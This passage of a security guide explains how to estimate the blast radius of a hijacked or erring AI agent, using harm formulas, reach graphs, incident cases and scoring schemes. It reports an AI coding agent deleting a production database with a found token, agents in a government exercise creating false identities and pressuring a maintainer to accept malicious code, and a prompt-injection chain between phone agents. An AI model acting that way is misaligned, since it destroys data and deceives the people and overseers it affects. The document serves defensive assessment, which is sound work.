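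Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier to judge each action. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the study. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison finds auto mode better than constant approval requests but wants more independent confirmation. In his example, an agent follows a software package's instructions to download some files before running a test. The download command runs a second package that steals data, but it looks routine, and a human approver would probably miss it too.

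A classifier of this kind affects only how likely an attack is to succeed, so the analyst should record it next to the harm estimate without changing the estimate. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### The harm formula

For an action that an attacker can repeat, the estimate is:

harm per call × calls per minute × minutes until stopped

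For the retailer's agent, at 60 calls a minute for 30 minutes, the formula gives:

| Worst outcome | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent refunds | $500 × 60 × 30 | $900,000 |
| Customer records read or changed | 100 × 60 × 30 | 180,000 records |

The second figure is 90 per cent of the database. Since the call limit applies to each tool separately, both outcomes could happen in the same half hour.

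The number of minutes is usually the least certain of the three factors. It should cover the time from the attacker's first call until the access stops working, including the time before anyone notices. McKerchar warns that security software on a computer detects execution, not intent, so a destructive command from an agent may look normal. The retailer's payment system would have the same problem, because every fraudulent refund would use the right key and stay under $500. If detection took a day, the formula would give $43.2 million (500 × 60 × 1,440). The payments account would probably run out of money first, in which case its balance would be the better estimate.

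The result can therefore be too high. The retailer has only 200,000 customer records, so the total stops rising after about 33 minutes. Stealing the records may also take longer than reading them, because the model has to write them into an email or a web address. But an attacker could hijack several sessions at once, so the analyst should use the servers' limit unless something outside the model restricts the number of sessions.

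The formula can also give a figure that is far too low, because it assumes that the attacker works as fast as possible and that the retailer notices. An attacker who read one record a minute might not trigger any alarm and would have the whole database in 139 days. The formula is also useless when a single call, such as one that deletes a database, does all the damage.

The formula treats every record as equally harmful, although a customer could be in danger if a violent former partner got their address. It leaves out the cost of recovery and the harm to people outside the organisation. It also sizes each tool separately, so it misses what an attacker could do by combining them. For example, the mailbox tool has no limit on recipients. If the mail provider accepted 100 addresses per message, the attacker could use the stolen records to send fraudulent email to 180,000 customers in the same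 30 minutes (100 addresses × 60 messages per minute × 30 minutes). Finally, the formula does not include access to further systems, which the analyst has to trace separately.

### The PocketOS database deletion

On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database with no attacker involved. Car rental businesses use PocketOS's software to manage bookings, payments and vehicles.

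In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When it found a mismatched credential, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains at Railway, its hosting company. The agent sent Railway's API one `volumeDelete` request, and nine seconds later the database and its backups were gone.

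The two companies' accounts differ on what the token could do and why the backups disappeared. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's reply in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

| Question | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| What could the token do? | Anything in Railway's API. Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource | Reach everything in the account. Narrower tokens were available for a workspace, a project or one environment |
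| Why did the backups go? | Railway stored them in the volume that the agent deleted | The deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable. Railway also keeps disaster backups offsite |

Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token could delete production data. Crane claims that tokens could not be limited by environment, but Abdelwahab's list of token types includes one that could. A token limited to staging should have prevented the deletion. But PocketOS needed to manage domains, presumably for its live service, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe a Railway token that could change domains but not delete volumes. The closest option was OAuth, which has finer permissions but is meant for outside apps acting for a user. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

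Crane quotes Railway's documentation, according to which wiping a volume deletes all its backups. PocketOS could not reach them and had to restore a three-month-old copy. The blast radius of a single request therefore included both the data and every recent backup that PocketOS could restore itself. Only Railway could undo the deletion, and more than 30 hours later it still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Railway later recovered the data, so at least one copy had survived, although Abdelwahab does not specify which.

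The harm reached people outside the company on Saturday morning, when customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their schedules from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Five days later, ABC News reported that the data had been restored, citing Crane and Railway (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

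Written instructions did not prevent the deletion. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. The rule covers only git, a tool for managing versions of code, and the agent had used a web request. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its earlier output, although Crane calls this one a confession. The API request is much better evidence of what the token allowed.

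Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped, a 48-hour window to undo a volume deletion, but it covered only the website, and deletions through the API took effect immediately. An analyst who tested only the website would have wrongly classed volume deletion as reversible. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API (*Changelog #0288*, 1 May 2026), and Abdelwahab says that it now delays the deletion of backups too.

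Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which gives agents a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The server would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, because that agent could run shell commands and had found a token that let it call the API directly.

With the new delay, the analyst can class a volume deletion as reversible for 48 hours, after checking that the same token can't shorten the delay. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so he would have had plenty of time. If nobody had looked at the system until Monday morning, the 48 hours would have passed.

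## Following access into other systems

An attacker who gets into a system through the agent's tools may find a password, a login link or a way to run code that gives access to another system. This is common because organisations connect their systems, and each connection relies on a stored credential. The analyst therefore works out the agent's reach, which is every system an attacker could get to from the agent, either directly or using access found in other systems.

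### Drawing the reach graph

The analyst draws these connections as a graph. Each node is a credential, an account, a data store or a host (a computer or container that runs programs). An edge from one node to another means that an attacker who controls the first can control or access the second. For example, a shared drive has an edge to a database if a file on the drive contains the database's password.

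The procedure has four steps:

1. Mark as reached every system that the agent's tools can open with their present credentials.
2. For each newly reached node, list what an attacker there could read, change, send or run, and check whether any of it yields another credential, account, data store or host.
3. Add an edge to each new node, provided that the effective permission covers the step, and mark the node as reached.
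4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing new.

The procedure always ends, even when systems give access to each other, because an organisation has a finite number of systems and the analyst adds each one only once. If the mailbox can reset the wiki's password and a wiki page contains the mailbox's password, the analyst adds both and moves on.

Some edges require two nodes at once. For example, an account may require both a password and a code sent to a mailbox. The analyst should recheck these edges every round, because the agent may reach the missing node later. If Rₙ is the set of nodes reached after n rounds, then Rₙ₊₁ is Rₙ plus every node whose conditions Rₙ satisfies. The reach is the first Rₙ for which Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ.

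### The Vercel breach

Vercel hosts websites and web applications for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed that an intruder had read some of its customers' environment variables, settings that a program reads when it runs and that often include keys and passwords. The intrusion began at Context.ai, a small company whose office software let AI agents act in users' other applications.

| From | To | What connected them |
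|---|---|---|
| Context.ai's cloud environment | A Vercel employee's OAuth token | Context.ai held tokens for its users |
| The token | The employee's Google Workspace account | The employee had granted broad permissions |
| The Workspace account | The employee's Vercel account | Vercel doesn't specify |
| The Vercel account | A Vercel environment | Vercel doesn't specify |
| The environment | Customers' environment variables | The intruder could list and decrypt those not marked "sensitive" |

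Most of this account comes from Vercel's bulletin (2026). Context.ai's statement, *Security Update* (2026), adds the detail about the token. According to that statement, at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All", and Vercel's settings appear to have allowed this. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so a list of Vercel's suppliers might not have included Context.ai. Trend Micro, a security company, puts the start one step earlier, with a malware infection at Context.ai in about February. Neither Vercel's bulletin nor Context.ai's statement mentions that infection.

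Context.ai had already found the intrusion in March and shut down the affected environment. It learned only in April that the intruder had probably taken OAuth tokens as well. Shutting down a server does not revoke tokens already copied from it.

If an analyst at Vercel had known about the employee's grant but looked only at its scopes, the worst outcome they found would have been the loss of one person's mail and files. Three edges further on, the intruder could read other companies' API keys and database passwords. Those could open the customers' own systems, so Vercel told customers to replace any value not marked "sensitive" and warned that deleting a Vercel project would not make its keys safe. The "sensitive" setting, which protects values from being read, would have removed the last edge in the table.

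### The Salesloft Drift token theft

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the investigators it hired. Between March and June 2025, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. They then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems. Salesloft does not explain how the attacker got from GitHub to AWS, though Mandiant's summary says the attacker used GitHub tokens to search for secrets and copied some from environment variables.

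Google threat researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from 8 to 18 August the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems, then searched the exports for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data warehouse. The researchers believe the main aim was to collect credentials, so the attacker seems to have wanted Salesforce mostly as a route to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

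The early advice to customers covered too few of Drift's connections. On 26 August, Google reported that Salesloft had indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Anyone who had built the access graph from Drift's token store would have included all of those connections from the start.

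The email tokens opened only the accounts that someone had connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same company. Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in Salesloft's main application and verified that the application was technically separate from Drift.

### Why stolen tokens and hijacked agents share a map

In both cases the attacker stole tokens, and neither Vercel nor Salesloft reports that anyone hijacked a language model. The graph would still be the same for a hijacked agent from the first system onward. Salesforce and Google Workspace accept a valid token whether a thief, a hijacked agent or a working agent sends it, and the attacker finds the same things inside either way.

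An attacker who steals the agent's credentials can ignore the limits in its tools. One who hijacks the agent must work within those limits at first, but may soon find a credential that works from their own computer. The analyst should therefore record which edges work only through the agent and which ones give the attacker a credential to use elsewhere.

A breach in May 2026 came closer to a hijack. Composio (2026), which connects AI agents to other services, reports that an attacker gained a foothold in an internal agentic tool that monitored its systems and reported faults. The attacker used that tool to reach the automated systems that repair faulty connectors, then registered malicious tool definitions and eventually ran their own code in the sandbox where Composio executes tools. Composio does not explain how the attacker took over the monitoring tool, so the method may not have been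 prompt injection.

The tool was meant for maintenance, but the breach exposed 5,001 GitHub connections belonging to Composio's customers and users. One leaked GitHub token gave access to Composio's own production code. The attacker probably also had access to a cache containing 5,241 API keys.

### Edges that analysts often miss

Documents, tickets and messages often contain passwords and keys, even though nobody lists them as places where the organisation keeps secrets. In the Drift case, the attacker looked for credentials in ordinary sales and support data. Larsen and colleagues advise affected companies to search their Salesforce records for words such as "password" and "secret", and for the letters `AKIA`, which begin a common type of AWS key. An analyst can run the same search on everything the agent can read, preferably with the agent's own credential, because an administrator's search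 would also return documents that the agent cannot open.

An attacker who can read a mailbox can get into any account that lets its owner reset a password or sign in by email, by requesting the link and reading it when it arrives. Composio found that its attacker had used some employees' Gmail tokens to get into auxiliary systems through "magic links", which sign in whoever opens them. Searching the mailbox for old reset and welcome messages will show many of the services registered to that address.

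Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain*, written by someone at the email security company Material, describes the Vercel and Composio breaches as the same attack, in which the attacker started with a stolen OAuth token, read mail and files, and then used stored credentials and login links to reach other accounts. The companies' bulletins only partly support this. Vercel doesn't mention reset links, and Composio places the initial foothold in its monitoring tool without saying when the attacker used the Gmail tokens. Attackers can move from a mailbox to other accounts, but these two cases don't show how often they start with a mailbox.

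An agent that can change code may also be able to run it. When someone proposes a change, a build system may automatically test the new code before anyone reviews it, using the build system's own credentials. An attacker could add a line that copies those credentials to an outside site. Protecting the main branch would not prevent this if the test runs on every branch. The analyst needs to find out which jobs run unreviewed code and which secrets those jobs receive.

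The agent's host may reach addresses that the public can't, such as an administration page or a database that accepts any request from inside the company's network. In the cloud, these include the local address that issues tokens for an attached service account. That account may have access as broad as the one in the Vertex AI case. An analyst should test these addresses from the agent's host, because a laptop on the office network may get different results.

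Another agent may act on what the hijacked agent writes. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes an example with two agents on a phone. A user asks the first to read a new text message, which contains an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall Slack. The first agent cannot remove apps, but it passes the request to the settings agent, which uninstalls Slack. The paper's defence blocks this final step. Without such a control, the graph needs an edge from the text-message agent to everything the settings agent can do.

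*Airlock* (2026) points out that agents in separate branches of a system may read the same workspace or memory, so data can cross between branches that share no permissions, even if the agents never message each other. It describes a running service in which people talk to an assistant that can control a desk lamp. After the assistant read one corrupted schedule entry, the error stayed in its memory and affected every later turn. A separate automation agent was unaffected. Stopping the faulty agent's team protected the lamps only by shutting down the assistant, and blocking every device command also stopped the automation agent from doing its work.

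The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that corrupt data can spread through shared memory faster than checks on individual agents can contain it, because each agent trusts the memory. Suppose the retailer adds a warehouse agent that reads the notes on customer records and can order replacement goods. A hijacked support agent could write "replacement approved" in a thousand notes. The inventory of the support agent's permissions would show only that it can edit records, but the attacker could use it to get goods shipped.

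### Open internet access

An agent with open internet access can use systems it has no credentials for, because many services let anyone create an account. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw this happen in July 2026 in a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times across seven models. The models worked inside virtual machines with open internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off.

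AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

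None of the agents broke out of its sandbox. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so they could download tools. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, describes this as a failure of authority, in which an agent could do more than it was meant to. A reach graph should show such a gap before the agent runs. An analyst who listed only the credentials AISI had issued could have missed GitHub, because the agent created its own accounts.

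The runs also created an access path between agents. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Running the agents in separate virtual machines did not prevent this, because they could all read the same public website.

Agents behaved this way in 10 of 122 runs, about 8 per cent. That figure is not an estimate of how often deployed agents would do so, because the misuse filters were off and, in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The actions still belong in the graph because the network allowed them and agents took them.

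The analyst should add an "open internet" node, with edges to services that accept new accounts, people the agent can contact, and public pages that other agents read. What the agent can do through this node depends on its tools. An agent that can run programs can register accounts and upload files. One that can only open web pages may be unable to do either, but it can still leak data through the URLs it requests.

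### The retailer's graph

The retailer's analyst starts with the four systems that the support agent's credentials give access to, then follows the edges from each one. Each node's weight is an invented score from 0 to 10 for the harm an attacker could do there. The container's service account scores 0 because an attacker could use it only to reach other nodes.

| Round | Node | How the attacker gets there | Weight |
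|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Support mailbox | Ben's token | 5 |
| Start | Customer database | The database key | 8 |
| Start | Refund system | The payments key | 7 |
| Start | Wiki | The token of the employee in session | 3 |
| 1 | Payment company's dashboard | A password reset link sent to the support mailbox | 9 |
| 1 | Container's service account | Web fetch opens the local address that issues its token | 0 |
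| 1 | Website's code repository | A key on a wiki page that Farah can open | 3 |
| 2 | Database backups | The service account can read the bucket that contains them | 8 |
| 2 | Live website | The build system publishes changes to the code automatically | 10 |

A third round adds nothing. The website's server has a key to the customer database, but that is already on the graph.

Two of the edges depend on details the analyst has to check. The payment company might require a code from an employee's phone as well as the reset link, which would keep the attacker out of the dashboard. The local address might reject the web fetch tool's request, because cloud platforms can require a special header that a simple tool cannot add. The analyst should record anything that blocks an edge, since someone could later change that setting.

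*Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) turns such a graph into a single number. It gives each service v a weight w(v) and adds up the weights of every service an attacker can reach from a set of compromised nodes S:

BR(S) = Σ w(v), for every v in Reach(S)

The weights of the retailer's four starting systems add up to 23, and those of the full graph add up to 53, so more than half of the weight is in systems missing from the tool inventory. The total is a rough guide at best, because the backups contain mostly the same customers as the database, so it includes the loss of their records twice.

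The paper also multiplies each starting point's total by the probability that an attacker compromises it. Suppose the support agent has a total of 53 and a 10 per cent chance of being hijacked in a year, while an administrator's account has a total of 200 and a 1 per cent chance. The agent contributes 5.3 and the administrator's account contributes 2. Both probabilities here are guesses, but they show how an agent that reads strangers' email can deserve more concern than an account with much greater access.

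Through the extra nodes, the attacker could also get around limits used in the harm estimate. They could download all 200,000 customer records at once from the latest backup, rather than reading 180,000 in 30 minutes. The dashboard has no $500 cap on refunds. The attacker could also change the live website's checkout page to copy card numbers as customers type them, which none of the agent's own tools would allow.

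Revoking the agent's access after 30 minutes would not end this attack either. By then the attacker may have set a new password on the dashboard and copied the repository key. The retailer would have to change the password and the key separately, and it could do so quickly only if someone had already drawn the graph.

### What BloodHound and similar tools can find

Software can draw much of the graph automatically from records of who has permission to do what. One prominent tool, BloodHound, made by the security company SpecterOps, started with Active Directory, the standard system for managing accounts on Windows networks. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) traces the approach to a 2009 paper by Dunagan, Zheng and Simon. They described an "identity snowball attack", in which an intruder uses one compromised account to gain access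 to others and eventually looks for a route to a high-value target.

Given a starting point, BloodHound finds the path with the fewest hops to a domain administrator's account, which controls the network. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) explains that fewer hops mean fewer chances for the attack to fail or be noticed. Both attackers and defenders use BloodHound. Blast radius analysis requires more than the shortest path to one target, so the analyst needs to search outward from the agent's accounts and keep every node found, including those far from the domain administrator, such as a customer database.

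A graph of Active Directory alone would miss much of a modern company. Kohler (2026) notes in *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* that identity is now spread across systems such as Okta, GitHub and AWS, each with its own rules. BloodHound now covers more of them. Version 8.0 introduced OpenGraph, which lets users load data from other systems, including GitHub and Snowflake, according to Help Net Security's *BloodHound 8.0 debuts with major upgrades in attack path management*. Techzine (2026) reported that the commercial edition had added support for Okta, GitHub and Mac computers.

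In July 2026 SpecterOps added Microsoft's agents to the commercial edition of BloodHound. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) gives the example of an employee who can use a Copilot Studio agent that runs on its maker's credentials. BloodHound draws an edge from the agent to the maker's account, then continues to the Azure resources the maker can open. It also follows agents into Power Automate, Microsoft's task automation service, where one workflow can start another that uses someone else's connection. It links Entra blueprints to the agent identities they control.

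The tool can also show who can change an agent. A colleague with permission to edit the agent's instructions could hijack it without prompt injection, and it would still use the maker's credentials.

SpecterOps leaves out relationships that it cannot yet collect reliably. The tool draws an edge from an agent to its maker only when it has confirmed that the agent doesn't act on behalf of the current user. It omits connection sharing, some permissions to run workflows, and several relationships, including those between agents, in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. Shamir argues that a graph is useful only if each edge has a defensible meaning. This policy suits a tool that tells busy administrators what to fix, but it makes the absence of a path weak evidence that no path exists. An analyst looking for the worst case should add the doubtful edges and mark them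 as unverified.

*AgentLens* (2026) uses a different kind of graph, one that maps the agent's own program. Its nodes are the program's components, and its edges show which components call others and where data passes between them. *AgentLens* then looks for paths from places where outside text enters to sensitive operations, and considers whether an attacker could get past the safeguards along the way. This could help an analyst find the tools that text from a stranger's email can influence, but the analyst would still need a map of the company's other systems.

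On the retailer's graph, a tool that reads the cloud platform's permissions should find the edge from the service account to the backups. It would probably miss the key on the wiki page, because permission records show who can open the page but not what it contains. SpecterOps's collector for Microsoft's agents is designed not to read credentials or the contents of secret stores. The password reset edge would also be missing unless someone had recorded which accounts use the support address. The analyst could search the wiki and the mailbox, then add both edges by hand with OpenGraph.

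## Setting the depth of testing from the consequences

The retailer's analyst now has an inventory, a set of harm estimates and a graph of the systems an attacker could reach. Most of this comes from settings, documents and arithmetic, so some of it is probably wrong, and the retailer needs tests to find the errors. Testers' time is expensive, and an agent that looks up shop opening hours doesn't need the weeks of work that an agent with a payments key might. The analyst therefore first rates the worst outcomes, then matches the depth of testing to the rating.

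### Taking the highest impact

The simplest rating rule comes from FIPS 199, a standard that NIST published in 2004 for US federal agencies. An agency rates the harm that would result if its information leaked (confidentiality), if someone altered it (integrity), or if nobody could use it (availability). Each rating is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. A system with several kinds of information takes the highest rating among them in each category. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the whole system takes the highest of its three ratings.

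With invented ratings, the retailer's agent would come out like this:

| Information or function | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support mail | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Customer records | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Refunds | Low | High | Low |
| Wiki | Moderate | Low | Low |
| **Whole agent** | High | High | Moderate |

Averaging the ratings would understate the risk, because an attacker can choose the worst outcome and ignore the rest. On a scale from 1 to 3, the agent's average would be 1.75, which is below moderate.

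The rule is coarse, since an agent with one dangerous tool gets the same high rating as an agent with ten. It can also rate an agent too low if the analyst applies it to one tool at a time. Web fetch opens only public pages and would rate low by itself, but a hijacked agent can use it to send out customer records. The wiki's integrity rating is also low, yet one of its pages contains the key that leads to the live website. The analyst should apply the rule to the list of worst outcomes, which already includes combinations of tools and the systems further along the graph.

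### OWASP's scoring system for agentic AI

OWASP has a more elaborate method, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The project released version 0.8 on 19 March, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). The security company Spektion still listed that as the current version in mid-2026.

AIVSS starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws. It then adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

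uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total of the assessor's scores for ten features of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The features are autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, work with other agents, and self-modification. The threat multiplier is 1 for a flaw that attackers already exploit, 0.97 for one with a working demonstration, and 0.5 for one that is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

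In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker slowly shifts the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1. The agent's factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. Adding this to the CVSS score gives a final score of 7.1, in the "High" band. OWASP's advice for cases where the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score fits blast radius analysis well. It advises the organisation to restrict the agent's tools, memory and autonomy, because patching the flaw won't lower the risk much.

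The scores are less useful for deciding what to test most. OWASP's ten example scenarios have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their final scores run only from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven in the "Critical" band and three in "High". OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so a team with those ten findings would have seven tied for first priority. A real list of findings might spread out more, because OWASP picked the scenarios to illustrate serious risks.

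Permissions affect the uplift less than an analyst might expect, because nothing in it measures how much data or money is at stake. OWASP's scoring guide gives 0 for tools if they are all read-only, even if they can read 200,000 customer records. It also gives 0 for identity to an agent with a fixed service account, while an agent that takes on each employee's identity could score 1. Suppose the retailer is choosing between the backup program's account and the employee's own token for the wiki tool. The token is safer, since in Farah's session it exposes 3,000 pages and the backup account exposes 12,000, but it could add about half a point to a flaw with a CVSS score of 5 (5 × 0.1 × 0.97). An assessor might correct for this in the CVSS score, which includes the loss of confidentiality. If the retailer raised its refund cap from $500 to $5,000, none of the ten factors in the uplift would have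 to change.

Another weakness in the arithmetic is that the levels 0, 0.5 and 1 are ordinal, meaning they show order but not distance. OWASP warns assessors not to average final scores for this reason, but its formula adds up ten ordinal values as though the steps between levels were equal. Giving an agent memory within a session therefore raises the sum as much as letting it act without human approval in a sandbox.

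The mitigation factor also doesn't suit enforced limits well. Strong safeguards multiply a score by 0.67, the lowest factor available, so even a 10 becomes a 6.7, which is "Medium". A cap that cuts the possible loss from $900,000 to $500 lowers the score by the same amount as one that cuts it to $500,000. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

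### AWS's four scopes

AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts whole agents, not individual flaws, into four groups. AWS illustrates each with an assistant that arranges meetings.

| Scope | What the agent may do | AWS's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Read and recommend, when a person asks | Finds free times but can't book them |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Make changes after a person approves each one | Proposes a time and waits for approval before sending invitations |
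| 3. Supervised agency | Make changes without approval once a person has started it | Picks a time and sends the invitations |
| 4. Full agency | Start work by itself | Notices in meeting notes that people agreed to meet, then books the meeting |

AWS introduced a scale of four scopes for agentic AI in *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (2025), and recommends stricter controls as the scope number rises. The scale combines agency, meaning the actions a system may take, with autonomy, meaning how far it decides without a person.

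As a result, the scope can be a bad guide to the blast radius. A coding agent that starts when a developer asks falls in Scope 3, even if it can find a token that deletes the production database, as the PocketOS agent did. An agent that starts on its own each morning and books a meeting room falls in Scope 4. The retailer's agent always has the same credentials but changes scope, because it acts on employees' requests during the day and on incoming email at night. AWS also suggests that basic user authentication and read-only service accounts are enough for the lower scopes. The backup program's access to the wiki would meet that description if it were read-only, but it would still expose every page.

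AWS recommends containing an agent with fixed controls outside it, rather than relying on its scope. These controls determine which tools and data the agent can use and which operations it can perform, and AWS presents the matrix as a way to decide how rigorous they should be. So the matrix can help a team decide how closely to monitor an agent, but the team shouldn't set the depth of testing from the matrix alone.

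Huang (2025) makes a similar criticism of the single scale in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*. His example is a fraud detection agent that continuously searches millions of transactions but can't block any of them. It is read-only, like Scope 1, but starts its own work, like Scope 4. He proposes a grid instead, with separate axes for the kind of access and the level of independence. He scores read-only access 1, write-only 2 and read/write 3, scores low, medium and high independence 1, 2 and 3, and multiplies the two scores.

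Huang's multiplication contradicts his own reasoning. The fraud detection agent scores 1 × 3 = 3, which calls for enhanced monitoring. An agent that can write but needs approval for every change scores 2 × 1 = 2, which calls for only standard controls. Yet Huang argues that the fraud detection agent is less risky because it can't change anything. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 only record an order, so he could equally have scored the access levels 1, 4 and 5. The writing agent would then score 4, and the fraud detection agent would still score 3. Since an equally valid choice of numbers reverses the ranking, it shouldn't determine where testers spend their time. Huang's view that read-only access is less dangerous here is also doubtful, since nobody can take back a million copied transactions.

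### The safety margin ratio

Another approach rates each action at the moment the agent attempts it. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on trust and authorisation in agents, propose a safety margin ratio (SMR), which borrows an idea from engineering. An engineer designs a bridge to carry more than its expected load, and the survey's authors want the trust in an agent to exceed the risk of its next action by a similar margin:

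SMR = (trust in beliefs × trust in intention) ÷ risk of the action

Beliefs are what the agent has taken in from its inputs, and the intention is its plan. The action runs if the ratio reaches an upper threshold. If the ratio falls between that threshold and a lower one, a person must confirm the action. If it falls below the lower threshold, the system refuses the action and raises an alert.

Suppose the retailer's agent has read an email from a stranger. The retailer assigns a trust of 0.5 to the agent's beliefs and 0.8 to its intention, so the numerator is 0.4. With thresholds of 1 and 1.5, a wiki search with a risk of 0.2 scores 2 and runs. A change of delivery address with a risk of 0.3 scores 1.33 and needs confirmation, and a refund with a risk of 0.5 scores 0.8 and fails. These numbers are invented, and the decisions depend heavily on them. If the retailer had assigned the beliefs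 a trust of 0.7, the refund would have gone to an employee for confirmation.

The ratio could be useful while an agent is running, because it allows the agent to do less after reading something suspicious, but it can't set the depth of testing. Blast radius analysis assumes that an attacker controls the agent's intentions, so trust is zero, and the ratio is zero for both a wiki search and a $500 refund. Only the risk of the action distinguishes them. The risk rating covers one action at a time, so each of 1,800 fraudulent $500 refunds could get the same score as a single refund would.

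### Where consequences already set the depth

Several existing schemes require deeper checks where the stakes are higher. NIST's SP 800-53A, a guide to assessing security controls, gives assessors three methods: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing. For each method, the assessor chooses a depth (how closely to look) and a coverage (how many things to look at). Both can be basic, focused or comprehensive, in increasing order of rigour or scope. NIST describes basic coverage as a representative sample.

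For tests, the guide defines depth by what the tester knows about the inside of the system. The retailer could apply it to the $500 limit on refunds as follows:

| Depth | The tester's knowledge | Tests of the refund limit |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | Ask for $500, then $501 |
| Focused | Some | Also try another currency, several refunds on one order, and many requests at once |
| Comprehensive | Substantial, including the code | Also read the code that applies the limit, and look for any route to the payment company that avoids it |

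Separating depth from coverage lets the retailer test the refund tool comprehensively and only sample the wiki's 12,000 pages.

NIST lets organisations tailor the procedures to their own tolerance for risk and gives no formula for choosing the level. ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?*, an article on the current revision, explains that organisations use their risk assessments to decide how extensive, rigorous and intense the checks should be. In a related control, reproduced on myctrl.tools, NIST also leaves organisations to set the breadth and depth of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. An organisation without an estimate of its worst outcomes would have little to base those choices on.

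OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) has 191 requirements, such as checking that an agent's credentials change on a defined schedule. They are divided into three levels, a structure copied from OWASP's checklist for web applications, the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS). Level 1 applies to every AI application. OWASP recommends Level 2 for production systems, customer-facing AI and personal data, and Level 3 for critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, high-value targets and regulated industries. The retailer's agent would need at least Level 2 because it deals with customers and their data. That would still be true if it could refund only $5, so the level gives the retailer a minimum set of checks but doesn't determine how thoroughly to test the refund limit.

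Google requires a security assessment at least every 12 months for apps that request a restricted scope, such as `gmail.readonly`, and store the data on a server or send it through one. The assessment programme, called CASA, is based on ASVS. Because the requirement depends on the kind of access requested, developers can't avoid it by describing their app as harmless. However, an app that requests only `gmail.send` doesn't trigger the assessment, despite the risk of fraud. Google also exempts apps that a company builds only for its own staff, so the retailer might never face the requirement.

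OWASP's AIVSS document comes closest to what an agent's owner needs. It recommends that a committee of security, privacy and engineering staff classify each agent as high, moderate or low risk, using the scores and their own judgment. The class determines how deeply the organisation reviews and tests the agent before release, and whether testers make extra attempts to attack it. The document doesn't prescribe which tests each class requires or how many days they should take.

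### An illustrative three-level plan

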